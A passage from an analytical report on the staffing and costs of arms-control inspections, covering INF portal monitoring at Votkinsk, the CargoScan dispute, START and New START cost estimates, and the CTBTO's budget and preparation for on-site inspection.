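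At some former SS-20 bases, inspectors needed neutron detectors as well as tape measures. The Soviet Union planned to convert these bases for the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty did not ban, and American negotiators argued that an SS-25's sealed canister could hide an SS-20. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so they gave off different patterns of neutrons. In the summer of 1989, an American team took reference readings from both types. On later visits, inspectors measured the neutrons outside each canister, and the host had to open any canister whose reading differed from the reference by more than 50 per cent. The inspectors could also choose one at random for opening, whatever the readings.

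## Resident inspectors at the factory gate

The resemblance between the SS-20 and the SS-25 caused more difficulty at the factory than at the bases. The Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, in a closed city of 100,000 people about 1,000 kilometres north-east of Moscow, was still assembling the SS-25. Harahan explains that the missile left the plant in canisters and railcars much like those once used for the SS-20. Inside the canister, the SS-25's second stage was 20 centimetres longer than the SS-20's, which measured 2.87 metres.

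Occasional visits could not have shown what left the plant by rail between them, so the treaty let each side station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other side's plants, day and night, for up to 13 years. The inspectors could not go inside. Both sides would lose the right to station inspectors if, after the treaty's second year, the Soviet Union went 12 months without assembling missiles of this kind.

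American inspectors started at Votkinsk on 2 July 1988, and Soviet inspectors started at Magna, Utah, three days later. Magna was included for reciprocity, since work on the Pershing II had ended there in June 1987. Even so, 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left the plant each week.

### What happened when a vehicle left

The host country had to fence the plant and send every vehicle that could hold a banned missile through a single portal, served by at most one road and one railway line. The plant could have two other exits, which sensors monitored. Before a large, heavy shipment reached the portal, the host country declared whether it contained a missile or missile stage of at least the banned size.

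| Vehicle | What the inspectors could do |
|---|---|
| Too small or too light to hold a banned missile | Measure or weigh it, then let it go |
| Large enough, but declared to hold no missile | Look inside, and have the host show that any large container or covered object was harmless |
| Declared to hold a missile or stage | Weigh and measure the canister from outside, take an X-ray image, and choose up to eight canisters a year for opening |

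When the inspectors chose a canister, the host opened the front end and left the missile inside while the inspectors measured the length and diameter of its stages. Each month the team leader gave the escorts a report in English and Russian listing the declared missiles that had left the factory.

Eight openings a year gave some deterrence but left large gaps in detection. If the plant shipped 50 missiles in a year and one was a disguised SS-20, eight random openings would have a 16 per cent chance of finding it. With five disguised missiles, the chance of finding at least one would be about 60 per cent (own assumption and arithmetic). An X-ray of every declared canister would close most of that gap, which is why the United States regarded the imaging system as critical.

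Neither side used everything the treaty allowed. The United States did not install scales at Votkinsk, and the Soviet Union did not install an X-ray system at Magna. Soviet inspectors at Magna checked rocket motors with a tape measure and a fixed measuring rod. At first they looked for anything longer than 3.68 metres and wider than 1.02 metres, the size of the Pershing II's first stage. An agreement of December 1989 cut the length threshold to 3.25 metres.

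### The people behind one gate

Keeping one position filled at all times takes five people, since a year has 8,760 hours and someone who works 220 eight-hour days covers 1,760 of them (own arithmetic). This assumes the five live at home and have no other duties.

In the first weeks at Votkinsk, each shift had a duty officer and three inspectors, and American policy was to work in pairs. At the basic ratio of five people per position, those four positions would take 20 people. The United States used its full allowance of 30, partly because inspectors at a remote site need support staff. The Hughes Technical Services Company, a contractor, supplied up to 23 of the 30, including linguists, electronic technicians, civil engineers, physician assistants and chefs. OSIA supplied the site commander, the deputy and the treaty specialists.

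The specialists stood watch as well. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who began working at Votkinsk for Hughes in February 1991, described 12-hour shifts several times a week in a small metal building full of monitoring equipment. With four positions and 30 people, each person would average about 22 hours a week, or just under two shifts (own arithmetic). Her account suggests that some people stood more watches than others, or that shifts had grown since 1988.

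The shorter each person's stay, the more people the payroll must include to fill a post. For the first 16 months, Colonels Douglas Englund and George Connell took turns as site commander, changing every three to four weeks, so one post required two senior officers. Later commanders usually stayed for one or two months. Contractors could stay much longer. In November 1992, Sanders was about to spend her second Christmas on site. The 30 people there lived on about 2.5 acres (one hectare), had to ask a day ahead to leave, and always went out under escort.

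The table assumes that staff spend either nine or six months a year on site, and that ten people in the home country support them. At least seven officers were working on portal monitoring at headquarters in spring 1988, though some later served at Votkinsk.

| Staff counted | Total for four positions | Per position |
|---|---|---|
| Basic ratio, staff living at home | 20 | 5 |
| Inspectors on site at Votkinsk | 30 | 7.5 |
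| Payroll, nine months a year on site | 40 | 10 |
| Payroll, six months a year on site | 60 | 15 |
| Payroll with ten support staff at home | 50 to 70 | 12.5 to 17.5 |

Only the figure of 30 comes from the record; the rest are this report's calculations. A post near a large city, such as one at a data centre, could come closer to the basic ratio because staff could live nearby and use local doctors and restaurants.

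The inspected side also needs staff. Escorts accompanied the Soviet inspectors at the Magna portal. Keeping two escorts on duty at all times would take ten people (own calculation). OSIA staff also drove the inspectors to the service clubs, community groups and sports events that invited them.

### Building and running the post

The Hughes contract, awarded in June 1988, was worth $1.8 million. Harahan does not say how long it ran. If it covered one year, each of the 23 places cost about $78,000, or $203,000 in 2025 dollars (own arithmetic). The 2025 figure is slightly low because it uses the 1989 conversion factor for a 1988 price.

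Adding OSIA's own staff to the contract gives a rough yearly staff cost of $3.0 million, or about $7.8 million in 2025 dollars (own assumptions and arithmetic). OSIA's staff account for $1.2 million of this, assuming 24 people at $50,000 each. The 24 are two people for each of the agency's seven positions on site, plus ten at home. The estimate excludes food, fuel, electricity, flights and new equipment, so the real running cost was higher.

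The earlier estimate of the cost per mission assumed that portal work at the two sites took $10 million to $20 million of OSIA's 1989 budget, far more than the staff cost at Votkinsk. The escorts at Magna would explain part of the difference, and the rest would have to come from transport, equipment and construction. Fiscal 1989 was the main building year, so its spending would overstate the cost of running the post in a normal year.

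Permanent housing, which the host country built at the inspecting country's expense, was one of the largest expenses. For the Soviet team, the United States proposed a $1.6 million apartment complex in West Jordan, Utah, with a clubhouse, swimming pool and tennis court. That was about $53,000 for each of 30 residents, or $138,000 in 2025 dollars (own calculation). Soviet engineers built the American compound beside the Votkinsk plant, with three dormitories, an office building, a warehouse and a sauna. Harahan gives no price for it. Until the spring of 1989 the Americans lived in temporary quarters, at first in a hotel 15 kilometres from the plant, with Soviet escorts taking each shift to work by bus.

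The treaty also required the inspecting side to pay for utilities, basic building materials, site preparation and transporting equipment from the point of entry. All the furniture and equipment for the American compound came from the United States. In January 1989 alone, the Air Force flew ten cargo planes of supplies to Izhevsk, the nearest large city.

### CargoScan

The most complex equipment on the site was CargoScan, an X-ray system for railcars. A cable pulled the railcar between an X-ray source and a detector, and the image let inspectors measure the missile's second stage without opening the canister. CargoScan was still in development when Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty. OSIA worked with other government agencies to get it to Votkinsk, so OSIA's budget may not include the cost of designing it. Harahan's account of the post gives no price for the system.

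The treaty gave the Americans the right to use an imaging system, called CargoScan, but they depended on the Soviets at almost every step. Soviet officials had to approve the technical documents, Soviet engineers had to put up the building, and after the Americans tested the system, Soviet officials had to approve the operating procedures. By June 1989, a year after the treaty took effect, the traffic lights, cameras and vehicle sensors were working, but CargoScan was not. Its modules were in place by mid-November, and the X-ray source followed in January 1990. American experts then declared it ready.

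In late February, Soviet officials raised objections about X-ray safety, the storage of the magnetic tapes and joint operating procedures. Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, the American site commander, replied that the treaty and the December 1989 agreement already covered these points. On 1 March the plant declared a railcar carrying a missile. Peterson's team measured it by hand and asked to scan it, but the Soviet side refused. The two sides agreed to keep the railcar in a building inside the American compound, under constant American watch, while their governments considered the problem.

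On the evening of 9 March, plant officials announced that the railcar was leaving and that more would follow without scans. Peterson declared that the Soviet Union had denied the United States its treaty rights. He had photographs taken and asked the Soviet side to open the canister under the clause that allowed eight openings a year, and they complied. Two more missile railcars left that day after only a manual inspection. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze.

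Both governments then sent experts, who spent five days at the plant and agreed on technical and operational changes that met the Soviet concerns. According to Harahan, the changes did not reduce CargoScan's capabilities under the December agreement. CargoScan became operational on 21 March 1990, almost 21 months after the inspectors had arrived (own calculation), and until then the United States was paying for a resident team that lacked its main instrument.

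The dispute also shows the value of the openings, since Peterson's team could still look inside one canister when the machine was unavailable. The team had no comparable check on the two railcars that followed. An inspectorate that relies on new equipment needs a manual method that works from the first day, and a rule on whether shipments may leave while the two sides argue about the equipment.

An X-ray system for inspecting cargo at the Port of Tacoma in Washington State was developed directly from the one at Votkinsk, according to *Design and implementation of three-month intensive cargo inspection test* (Volberding, Reiter and Khan, 1995).

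### Votkinsk under START

Willford records that portal monitoring at Votkinsk continued without interruption through the collapse of the Soviet Union. START, in force from December 1994, gave the Americans a second legal basis for being there. Under the INF Treaty they had been looking for a banned missile among permitted ones. START limited mobile missiles, so the number of permitted missiles leaving the plant now mattered as well.

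The INF inspection rights ended in May 2001, but US inspectors stayed under START until that treaty expired in December 2009, more than 21 years after Englund's team arrived. If staffing stayed at the level estimated above, the post used between 1,100 and 1,500 staff-years in all (own arithmetic). New START, which followed START, has no resident inspectors. Its 18 visits a year, at 100 person-days each, would take about eight full-time inspectors (own arithmetic).

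### Residents or repeated visits

A staff of 50 to 70 people provides 11,000 to 15,400 person-days a year. At 100 person-days per visit, they could make 110 to 154 visits, or one every two to three days. The break-even point is much lower when measured in money, since the staff cost of $7.8 million would pay for about 31 visits at $250,000 each, or one every 12 days (own arithmetic throughout). This comparison makes visits look too expensive, because the $250,000 includes a share of OSIA's offices and support staff, while the $7.8 million includes little of either. The break-even point is probably between 30 and 150 visits a year.

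On cost alone, visits suit a site that needs checking once a month, and a resident team suits one that needs checking every other day. The INF Treaty's quota of 20 short-notice visits a year, spread over all the Soviet sites, took about 2,000 person-days. The resident post at Votkinsk took at least five times as many for one site (own arithmetic).

Visits are a poor substitute for resident inspectors at a factory gate, however, because a missile leaving the factory passes the gate only once, whereas one at a base is usually still there the next day. Inspectors who spent 20 randomly chosen days a year at the gate would have about a 5 per cent chance of being there for any one shipment (own arithmetic), and a smaller chance if the plant could hold back a suspicious railcar until they left. The INF rules for visits gave a site one hour after the inspectors named it to stop treaty items from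 leaving. This protected the count on the day of the visit but did not affect later shipments.

Portal monitoring could also suit plants too sensitive for inspectors to enter repeatedly, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. The office named site preparation as the major cost of inspections. A host must prepare the inside of a plant for every visiting team but not for a resident team, which stays outside. The host keeps this saving, so it would not appear in the inspectorate's accounts.

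Resident inspectors become harder to justify as the number of sites grows. Ten factories with teams like the one at Votkinsk would need 500 to 700 people (own arithmetic), whereas a visiting team can add a site at little extra cost. Sensors can reduce the staff needed at each site. At Votkinsk they covered the secondary exits, though inspectors still patrolled the 4.7-kilometre perimeter on foot.

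## What START inspections were forecast to cost and what they took

In the summer of 1990, while START was still under negotiation, American officials expected to keep resident inspectors at four or five Soviet missile plants instead of one, and to host Soviet inspectors at the same number of American plants. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) estimated the cost to the United States of START and four other pending accords on conventional forces in Europe, nuclear tests and chemical weapons.

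The office took the number of inspections from the draft treaties where they gave one. For most other figures it interviewed officials, who drew on two years of INF inspections. It estimated the total economic cost, which is what a private firm would charge to do all the work. That includes the cost of soldiers and aircraft the government already had, so the office warned readers not to treat its totals as additions to the federal budget.

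### The forecast

START was forecast to cost $410 million to $1.83 billion in one-time expenses, plus $100 million to $390 million a year for as long as it lasted. That was more than half the total for all five accords. In 2025 dollars, the yearly cost is about $250 million to $960 million (own arithmetic; the price index averaged 130.7 in 1990, which gives a factor of 2.463). The ranges are wide because negotiators had not settled how many inspections there would be or how much equipment each side would have to destroy.

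About 60 per cent of the one-time cost was for getting rid of American missiles, silos, bombers and submarine launch tubes (own arithmetic), which is disarmament rather than inspection. The table divides most of the remaining costs between American sites, where the United States would receive inspectors, and Soviet sites, where it would send them.

| Millions of 1990 dollars | American sites | Soviet sites |
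|---|---|---|
| One-time: baseline, closeout and technical inspections | 10 to 50 | 5 to 25 |
| One-time: preparing plants for resident inspectors | 60 to 350 | 10 to 100 |
| Yearly: short-notice inspections | 5 to 50 | 2 to 5 |
| Yearly: suspect-site inspections | 1 to 100 | 1 to 2 |
| Yearly: resident inspectors | 55 to 135 | 25 to 75 |
| Yearly total (own arithmetic) | 61 to 285 | 28 to 82 |

Hosting Soviet inspectors would cost the United States 2 to 3.5 times as much each year as sending its own inspectors (own calculation). Resident inspectors accounted for more than half of the yearly cost.

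The office's figures also suggest that the earlier estimate for the post at Votkinsk, $3.0 million a year in staff costs based on the Hughes contract, was too low. The office put the post's yearly cost at $10 million to $20 million. Much of the gap comes from pay, because the office assumed a rate of $500 a day for each contractor and two paid days for every day on site. The post's yearly cost would pay for 87 to 174 visits, even at the highest cost per visit the office thought likely (own arithmetic). That is one visit every two to four days, so the case for resident inspectors is weaker than the staff costs alone suggested.

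These totals exclude satellites. Using unclassified sources, the office guessed that one photographic satellite cost $1.25 billion to $1.75 billion, more than three years of START inspections would cost at the top of the office's range (own arithmetic). It doubted that the treaties would lead the United States to buy many more satellites.

### What the host pays

The visits themselves were forecast to be cheap. Sending ten inspectors to a Soviet base for a short-notice inspection would cost between $22,000 and $115,000 (about $283,000 in 2025 dollars) in pay, living expenses and flights, and receiving a Soviet team would cost about the same (own totals). The office assumed that staff would draw pay for twice the length of the visit, to cover preparation, debriefing and rest. On that assumption, ten inspectors on a seven-day visit, the usual length under INF, would need 140 person-days, somewhat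 more than the 100 estimated for an INF mission.

Lost working time could cost far more than the visit itself. The office put the disruption from one factory inspection at $100,000 to $5 million, including compensation to private owners for lost output. It expected 10 to 20 suspect-site inspections a year in the United States, which gives an annual total of $1 million to $100 million, the full range in the table (own arithmetic). Disruption at a military base would cost between nothing and $1 million.

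The host country also has to prepare its sites, and the two 1990 studies gave very different estimates of the cost. The Congressional Budget Office allowed $250,000 to $1 million per base for building changes, planning and practice inspections, and $50,000 to $250,000 per site for plans and covers to hide sensitive equipment from suspect-site inspectors. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that preparing some tens of sites might cost a few hundred million dollars, and many hundreds of sites tens of billions. If the smaller estimate means $300 million for 30 sites, it comes to $10 million per site (own assumption and arithmetic), at least ten times the Congressional Budget Office's figure for a base.

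Protecting secrets probably explains much of the difference. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote that most inspection spending goes on reducing the risk of intelligence losses. Under the INF Treaty, the United States reportedly spent about $100 million on communications security near the rocket plant at Magna so that Soviet inspectors could not eavesdrop. By comparison, CargoScan, the X-ray system at Votkinsk, cost about $40 million including research and development. The Magna money protected communications unrelated to the rocket motors under inspection, so a similar plant in an empty desert might not have needed it.

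Escorts were the other large item. The Congressional Budget Office counted 50 to 60 Americans for each three-week rotation at the American portal, compared with 30 at the post at Votkinsk. Interpreters had to be on duty at all times, escorts had to accompany inspectors whenever they left their quarters, and security staff had to protect them and prevent spying.

Short-notice visits tie up people at sites the inspectors never see. Before New START took effect, Kenneth Myers, then director of DTRA, told the Senate in *Implementation of New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty Inspection and Escort Provisions* (Myers, 2010) that Russia would have to give at least 32 hours' notice of a team's arrival but would not have to name the site until the team landed. DTRA would therefore alert every facility the team could choose from that airport. With 17 American facilities and two airports, one visit could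 put eight or nine sites on alert (own arithmetic, assuming an even split). The Air Force would then have to get the team to the chosen base within 24 hours. Staff there would have to partly dismantle the front of a missile, cover its warheads, and feed and house both the inspectors and their escorts. DTRA also helped bases rehearse, with its own staff playing the Russians.

These costs help explain why the United States did not ask for unlimited inspections. Since treaty rights are mutual, any right to enter Soviet sites would also admit Soviet inspectors to American ones. The Office of Technology Assessment considered an "anytime, anywhere" right to inspect suspect sites impractical, because it would maximise both the expense and the exposure of secrets, though it thought a limited right would still add confidence. Its other judgements were also qualitative:

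- Frequent visits to declared sites could drive cheating elsewhere, where a violator would need separate support facilities that satellites might spot.
- Closeout inspections could save later work, because a site that had changed status might need fewer visits.
- A country that refused a suspect-site visit could invite inspectors to a related site instead and show them as little as possible beyond its compliance.

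The office found no way to calculate how many inspections a given level of confidence would require, except in a few cases such as sampling missiles at a declared base.

### What START required in practice

The treaty that the two presidents signed in July 1991 was narrower than the one the Congressional Budget Office had priced.

| | Forecast, 1990 | START | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-notice visits a year, each side | 45 to 70 | 28 | 18 |
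| Baseline inspections | 100 to 200 Soviet and 20 to 30 American bases | One per declared facility | None |
| Plants with resident inspectors | 4 or 5 on each side | Mainly Votkinsk and one American plant | None |
| Soviet or Russian sites open to inspection | 100 to 200 | 60 | about 35 |
| American inspection teams | not given | 10 | 5 |

Cutting the resident posts to one on each side would by itself lower the forecast from $100–390 million a year to about $40–220 million (own arithmetic, dividing the office's resident costs by four or five plants).

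START's annual quota of 28 inspections covered only part of the work. The treaty set no yearly limit on inspections of new facilities, closed facilities or destroyed weapons, or on checks of mobile missile bases after exercises. Myers counts nine types of inspection in all, and the Congressional Research Service counts twelve. The difference matches the three types that accompanied exhibitions, at which one side displayed its weapons so that the other could record their features.

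Myers reports over 1,100 inspections in START's 15 years. He does not divide them by side, but his wording suggests that the total covers both. Full use of the quotas by both sides would account for 840, so at least 260 must have been of the unlimited kinds (own arithmetic). The 1990 forecast implies about 1,530 to 2,730 inspections over the same period, including baseline and elimination visits (own arithmetic), so the actual number was between 40 and 72 per cent of the forecast.

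The break-up of the Soviet Union in December 1991 delayed START inspections. It left long-range nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, and the treaty did not take effect until all four had joined and the last three had agreed to give the weapons up. OSIA had meanwhile trained its 12 START teams. At the Congressional Budget Office's rate of $250 a day per inspector, each year of waiting would have cost about $6.6 million for 120 inspectors (own arithmetic, assuming 220 paid days and no other duties).

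Many did have other duties, which is another reason to expect the real cost to be lower than the forecast. OSIA, and later DTRA, handled START, conventional forces, nuclear tests and reconnaissance flights together, so a linguist with no START visit that month could work on another treaty. The office's estimate of $60 million to $150 million a year for OSIA's share of START did not account for this sharing, because it priced each accord as if a contractor would handle it separately.

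### Why New START needed fewer visits

New START replaced START's nine or twelve types of inspection with two. Inspectors could make ten visits a year to bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers, and eight to places such as storage sites, repair shops and test ranges. A visit to a missile base combined two START inspections. The team counted the warheads on one missile of its choice, with no time limit, and then had 24 hours to check the rest of the base. Myers warned that the combined visit would be harder on both inspectors and base staff, so about a third fewer visits did not mean a third less work.

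Inspectors also had less to find out under New START. The two governments had counted each other's missiles for 15 years, and they agreed to skip baseline inspections at any site already open to inspection under START. Russia had about 35 sites, compared with 60 under START, so 18 visits could reach about 51 per cent of them in a year, compared with 47 per cent for START's 28 (own arithmetic). Russia was adding only six or seven missiles a year, whereas the Soviet Union had built dozens. A new database listed a serial number for every missile and the actual number of warheads on each deployed one, which gave inspectors more precise claims to check.

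Critics objected that New START had given up resident inspectors, which left the United States with no independent count of new missiles leaving the factory. Russia assigned the serial numbers itself, and inspectors could no longer check a base just after its mobile missiles returned from an exercise, when extra ones might slip in. American officials answered that Russia was building too few missiles to have much chance of hiding a significant number. That argument depends on the 15 years of START inspections before New START, so its quota is a poor guide for a new inspectorate with no such history.

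### Staff and spending under New START

START had allowed several inspection teams in a country at once, and DTRA had to be ready to keep four in Russia while receiving a Russian team at each American airport. New START allowed one at a time, so DTRA planned to cut its teams from ten to five. Each team had ten members. The chief, deputy, weapons specialist and two linguists were permanent, and the other five came from elsewhere in DTRA or from other agencies. Escort teams had the same permanent core, and staff from the inspected base filled the remaining places.

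The five teams therefore had 25 core posts. The missions themselves would take only about 12 full-time staff, assuming 18 visits abroad at 100 person-days each and 18 Russian visits at 50 each (own arithmetic). The core posts alone were twice that, and the full teams four times. The extra people covered training, rehearsals, standby duty at two airports and the need for several specialists on every team. DTRA as a whole had nearly 2,000 staff, but most of its work was unrelated to inspections.

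DTRA budgeted over $8 million for fiscal 2012 to train, equip and deploy its New START inspection, monitoring and escort teams, according to *Congress Must Demand Details of New START Implementation* (Spring and Dodge, 2011), written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposed the treaty. That is about $11.2 million in 2025 dollars, or $311,000 for each of the 36 missions the quotas allowed (own arithmetic). The per-mission figure is within the range of $250,000 to $500,000 estimated for an INF mission, although it leaves out military pay. Both sides came close to using their full quotas in the treaty's first 11 months, when the United States made 16 inspections and Russia made 17.

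Spring and Dodge suspected that the $8 million was only a small part of the Pentagon's costs for the treaty, and an official estimate soon supported them. In May 2011 James Miller, a senior Pentagon policy official, put the Defense Department's total cost for New START at $880.5 million to $1,169 million over ten years, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Quote of the Day* (2012). He called the estimate tentative because the department had not decided how to eliminate silos and convert bombers and submarine launchers. The $8 million for the teams was between 7 and 9 per cent of an average year's cost on those figures (own arithmetic). As in the 1990 forecast, most of the money probably went on changing the country's own forces.

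### The halt and the end of the treaty

New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. The United States and Russia extended the treaty by five years in early 2021, but Russia barred American inspectors from its sites in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023. When the treaty expired in February 2026, there had been no inspections for almost six of its 15 years.

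If DTRA had kept its teams at the 2012 level throughout the halt, they would have cost about $66 million in 2025 dollars without making any visits (own arithmetic). Myers's testimony and the 2012 budget predate the halt, so they cannot show how many people the agency kept, reassigned or lost. Sharing staff across treaties offered some protection against idle teams, but other work was shrinking too. The United States left the Open Skies Treaty on reconnaissance flights in November 2020 and suspended its part in the conventional forces treaty at the end of 2023. The agency still escorted international chemical weapons inspectors.

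Restarting inspections would take time even with experienced people. After START expired in December 2009, DTRA scheduled six months of instruction, mock inspections and examinations to certify its inspectors and escorts for New START, even though many of them already knew the Russian bases.

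## The CTBTO's budget, staff and preparation for on-site inspection

Unlike the American inspectors who lost access to Russian bases in 2020, the CTBTO's inspectors have never made a real inspection, because the test ban treaty is not in force. The organisation has prepared for one since its secretariat started work in March 1997, and pays for this from the same budget as the monitoring network and the data centre.

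### One budget in two currencies

The CTBTO's budget for 2025 was US$81.5 million plus €57.8 million, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Member states pay part of their bill in each currency, which reduces the CTBTO's losses when the dollar falls against the euro. The CTBTO reports a single total of $139.3 million by counting one euro as one dollar.

A euro was worth more than a dollar throughout 2025, so that total is too low. Each one-cent rise in the euro against the dollar adds about $580,000 to the budget's dollar value (own arithmetic), but does not increase what the organisation can buy with its euros in Vienna.

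| Dollars per euro | 2025 budget, $ million | 2026 budget, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (the CTBTO's budget rate) | 139.3 | 139.3 |
| 1.10 | 145.1 | 145.2 |
| 1.20 | 150.9 | 151.0 |

The last two rows are this report's calculations at assumed rates. For a comparison with an American agency, $145 million to $150 million is fairer than the published figure.

The 2026 total is the same as the 2025 total to the dollar, with $880,000 moved from the dollar part to the euro part, which the CTBTO calls zero nominal growth. *Navigating the CTBTO* (Mayhew and Höfter), a brief from a Vienna research centre, explains that member states have traditionally let the budget rise with prices but no further. For 2026 and 2027 they did not allow an increase for inflation. With prices about 3 per cent higher, the same sum buys roughly $4 million less in 2026 (own arithmetic). States softened the cut by giving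 up $12.4 million of a $26.1 million cash surplus from 2022 and 2023, most of which will go to the monitoring network.

Spending in 2025 was $158.0 million, $18.6 million more than the budget (own arithmetic). Some of the money came from earlier budgets, so the difference does not mean that the CTBTO overspent. It drew $23.5 million from its Capital Investment Fund and $11.9 million from multi-year funds. The General Fund, which pays for most of the year's work, accounted for the other $122.5 million (own subtraction) and finished 4.1 per cent under its limit. The exchange rate may also explain part of the gap. If the accounts converted euros at between $1.10 and $1.20, that would add $6 million to $12 million (own arithmetic).

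The CTBTO's budget has hardly changed in real terms for almost two decades. In May 2007 The Washington Times (2007) put it at $100 million a year, or about $155 million in 2025 dollars (own arithmetic, using a price index average of 207.3 for 2007 and a factor of 1.553). The 2025 budget was 3 to 10 per cent lower, depending on the exchange rate, but the 2007 figure is a round number, so this difference means little. The CTBTO had apparently reached its present size within ten years of opening and has stayed there, whereas OSIA's size changed with the treaties it served.

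### Who works there

The secretariat divides the budget into seven major programmes: the monitoring system, the data centre, on-site inspection, evaluation and audit, support for the governing bodies, administration, and legal and external relations. The annual report's finance chapter gives only a combined total, so staff numbers are the best guide to how the secretariat divides its work. At the end of 2025 the CTBTO had 325 people on fixed-term contracts, 13 more than a year earlier.

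| Field of work | Professional | General service | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Monitoring System | 47 | 31 | 78 | 24% |
| International Data Centre | 88 | 15 | 103 | 32% |
| On-site inspection | 25 | 8 | 33 | 10% |
| Quality management | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1% |
| Outside verification | 57 | 50 | 107 | 33% |
| Total | 221 | 104 | 325 | 100% |

The shares are this report's own calculations. The data centre is the largest division and has the highest proportion of professional staff among the three technical divisions, because its main work is analysing signals and writing the software that first sorts them.

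Local operators, not the 78 people in the monitoring division, run the stations, and at the end of 2025 the CTBTO had contracts covering 151 stations. The headcount also omits specialists whom governments lend at no charge. Spending in 2025 came to $486,000 per person for 325 people (own arithmetic), but much of that was not pay. The organisation committed $96.0 million that year to contracts and purchases.

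The CTBTO has 107 people outside verification, one for every two in it. Of these, 45 work in administration, 37 in legal and external relations, 12 in human resources, nine in the executive secretary's office and four in internal audit. OSIA could leave some of this work to the Defense Department, but an independent international body has to do it all. The CTBTO looks for staff in every region and publishes its website in six languages. Its lawyers negotiate tax exemptions, customs clearance and legal immunity with each of the 89 countries that host a monitoring facility. After almost 30 years, 50 of those countries have signed an agreement on these terms, and 42 of the agreements are in force. In 2025 the logistics staff processed 381 shipments, most of them to host countries.

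### Bills, late payers and gifts

The CTBTO bills its members according to the United Nations scale, adjusted for the few countries that belong to only one of the two bodies. A state that has not paid in full within a year of receiving its bill loses its vote until it pays, unless the other members accept that the cause was beyond its control.

The United States lost its vote this way in 2007, when it owed $38 million in contributions dating back to 2002. Its share was then nearly a quarter of the budget, so its payments were at least a year and a half behind (own arithmetic). CTBTO officials warned that they could not finish the monitoring network without the money, and that other countries might copy the Americans. Losing a vote is probably a mild penalty in a body that tries to decide everything by consensus.

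The CTBTO collected more than 90 per cent of the contributions due in 2022 and 2023, but the rate fell below 85 per cent in 2025. By 31 December it had received 84.3 per cent of the dollar contributions, down from 95.4 per cent a year earlier, and 83.5 per cent of the euro contributions, down from 93.4 per cent. If states owed the whole budget, the shortfall was about $12.8 million and €9.5 million (own arithmetic), several times the purchasing power the CTBTO will lose to the 2026 budget freeze.

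Only 104 of the 187 member states had paid in full. Russia was one of them and the United States was not, according to the CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026), which is updated weekly. The United States must still have paid something, because its share is 22 per cent, the largest on the UN scale, and less than 17 per cent of the total was unpaid (own inference).

In 2026 the number of states that had paid in full rose as follows:

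- 51 on 22 February, in the CTBTO's list for that week
- 91 on 21 June, when the CTBTO still listed Argentina, China and Egypt as having paid in part
- 95 on 23 August, by which time Argentina and Egypt had cleared their bills and China had not, as the CTBTO's later list records

Neither the United States nor Russia was among the 95 countries. Each country counts once on these lists, however much it owes, so Niue counts as much as Germany. The two largest contributors, the United States and China, together owe about two-fifths of the budget under the UN scale, so their payments affect the CTBTO's cash more than those of the next 50 small payers. In August 2026, *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (The Brussels Times) reported that funding problems were threatening the monitoring work.

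Gifts make up some of the difference. In 2025, thirteen governments, including the United States, gave money, equipment or staff, and the European Union gave a substantial grant. Norway's data centre supplied software and 20 years of historical data. Canada is providing two gamma-ray cameras for inspectors, with manuals and training, as well as a mapping specialist's salary and money to ship equipment to a field exercise. The annual report lists the donors but gives no value for most of the gifts, so the CTBTO's real resources are larger than its accounts by an unknown amount. Donors also choose how their gifts are used, so gifts cannot replace a missed contribution that would have paid for salaries or electricity.

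### The inspection that no state can request

Under the treaty, at least 30 of the 51 members of a future Executive Council must approve an inspection within four days of the request, and the team must reach the country within six days of the request. The inspectors may search up to 1,000 square kilometres, with no more than 40 people in the country at a time except while drilling. They have 60 days, and the council can add up to 70 more.

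A full team would therefore spend up to 2,400 person-days on the ground in 60 days, or 5,200 with the extension (own arithmetic). One INF inventory inspection took about 100 person-days, including preparation and travel, but an INF team did not have to search for the site.

Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's executive secretary, explained why inspections are needed in Chernenko's interview for the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*. The monitoring network can detect explosions of at least 500 tonnes of TNT, about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb's yield, anywhere in the world. The treaty also bans smaller explosions, and Floyd said the network would never be able to detect those with yields close to zero. Below the threshold, states would have to rely on confidence-building measures, on asking the suspected government for an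 explanation, and finally on inspection. The United States has accused China of testing in secret, which China denies, and neither government can use the treaty's inspectors to settle the dispute.

Inspectors would first fly over the area, with up to four of them recording what they saw on one shared map. On the ground, they would take infrared and radiation readings and collect samples, then use seismic and electrical instruments to look for disturbed rock or a cavity. The team would divide the area into zones, list its questions about each one, and send out small missions to answer them, using each mission's findings to decide where to send the next.

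### Keeping inspectors ready

The CTBTO has no standing inspection team. It trains people nominated by member states and calls them surrogate inspectors because nobody can be appointed as an inspector yet. At the end of 2025, 140 people were on the roster and 96 were in training, from 74 states. Together, that is about six people for each of the 40 places on a team (own arithmetic). A large reserve is sensible because most of them presumably have other jobs, and the team would have to leave within days and would need specialists in fields from seismology to radiation chemistry.

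The refresher programme takes little of each person's time. Between October and December, each person on the roster had to pass two timed online tests to keep a place. The three main classroom courses of 2025, on field logistics, report writing and data handling, had 64 participants and took about 300 trainee-days in total (own arithmetic). Another 45 experts from 21 states trained on the equipment in small groups at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, where the CTBTO keeps its stores.

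Equipment takes more money and more time. The division is paying for a prototype machine to measure argon-37, a radioactive gas that an underground nuclear explosion creates in the surrounding rock. In 2025 it also bought generators and five cargo-aircraft pods and tested a complete field laboratory. Thirteen experts from seven states went to a cave area in Slovakia to test seismic and electrical methods of finding underground cavities.

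Member states are also still drafting the operational manual for inspections, 30 years after the treaty opened for signature. An organisation with no date for its first inspection can put off hard questions, such as how much an inspected state may keep hidden. OSIA could not put them off because it had less than five months before its first inspections.

### Jordan and Namibia

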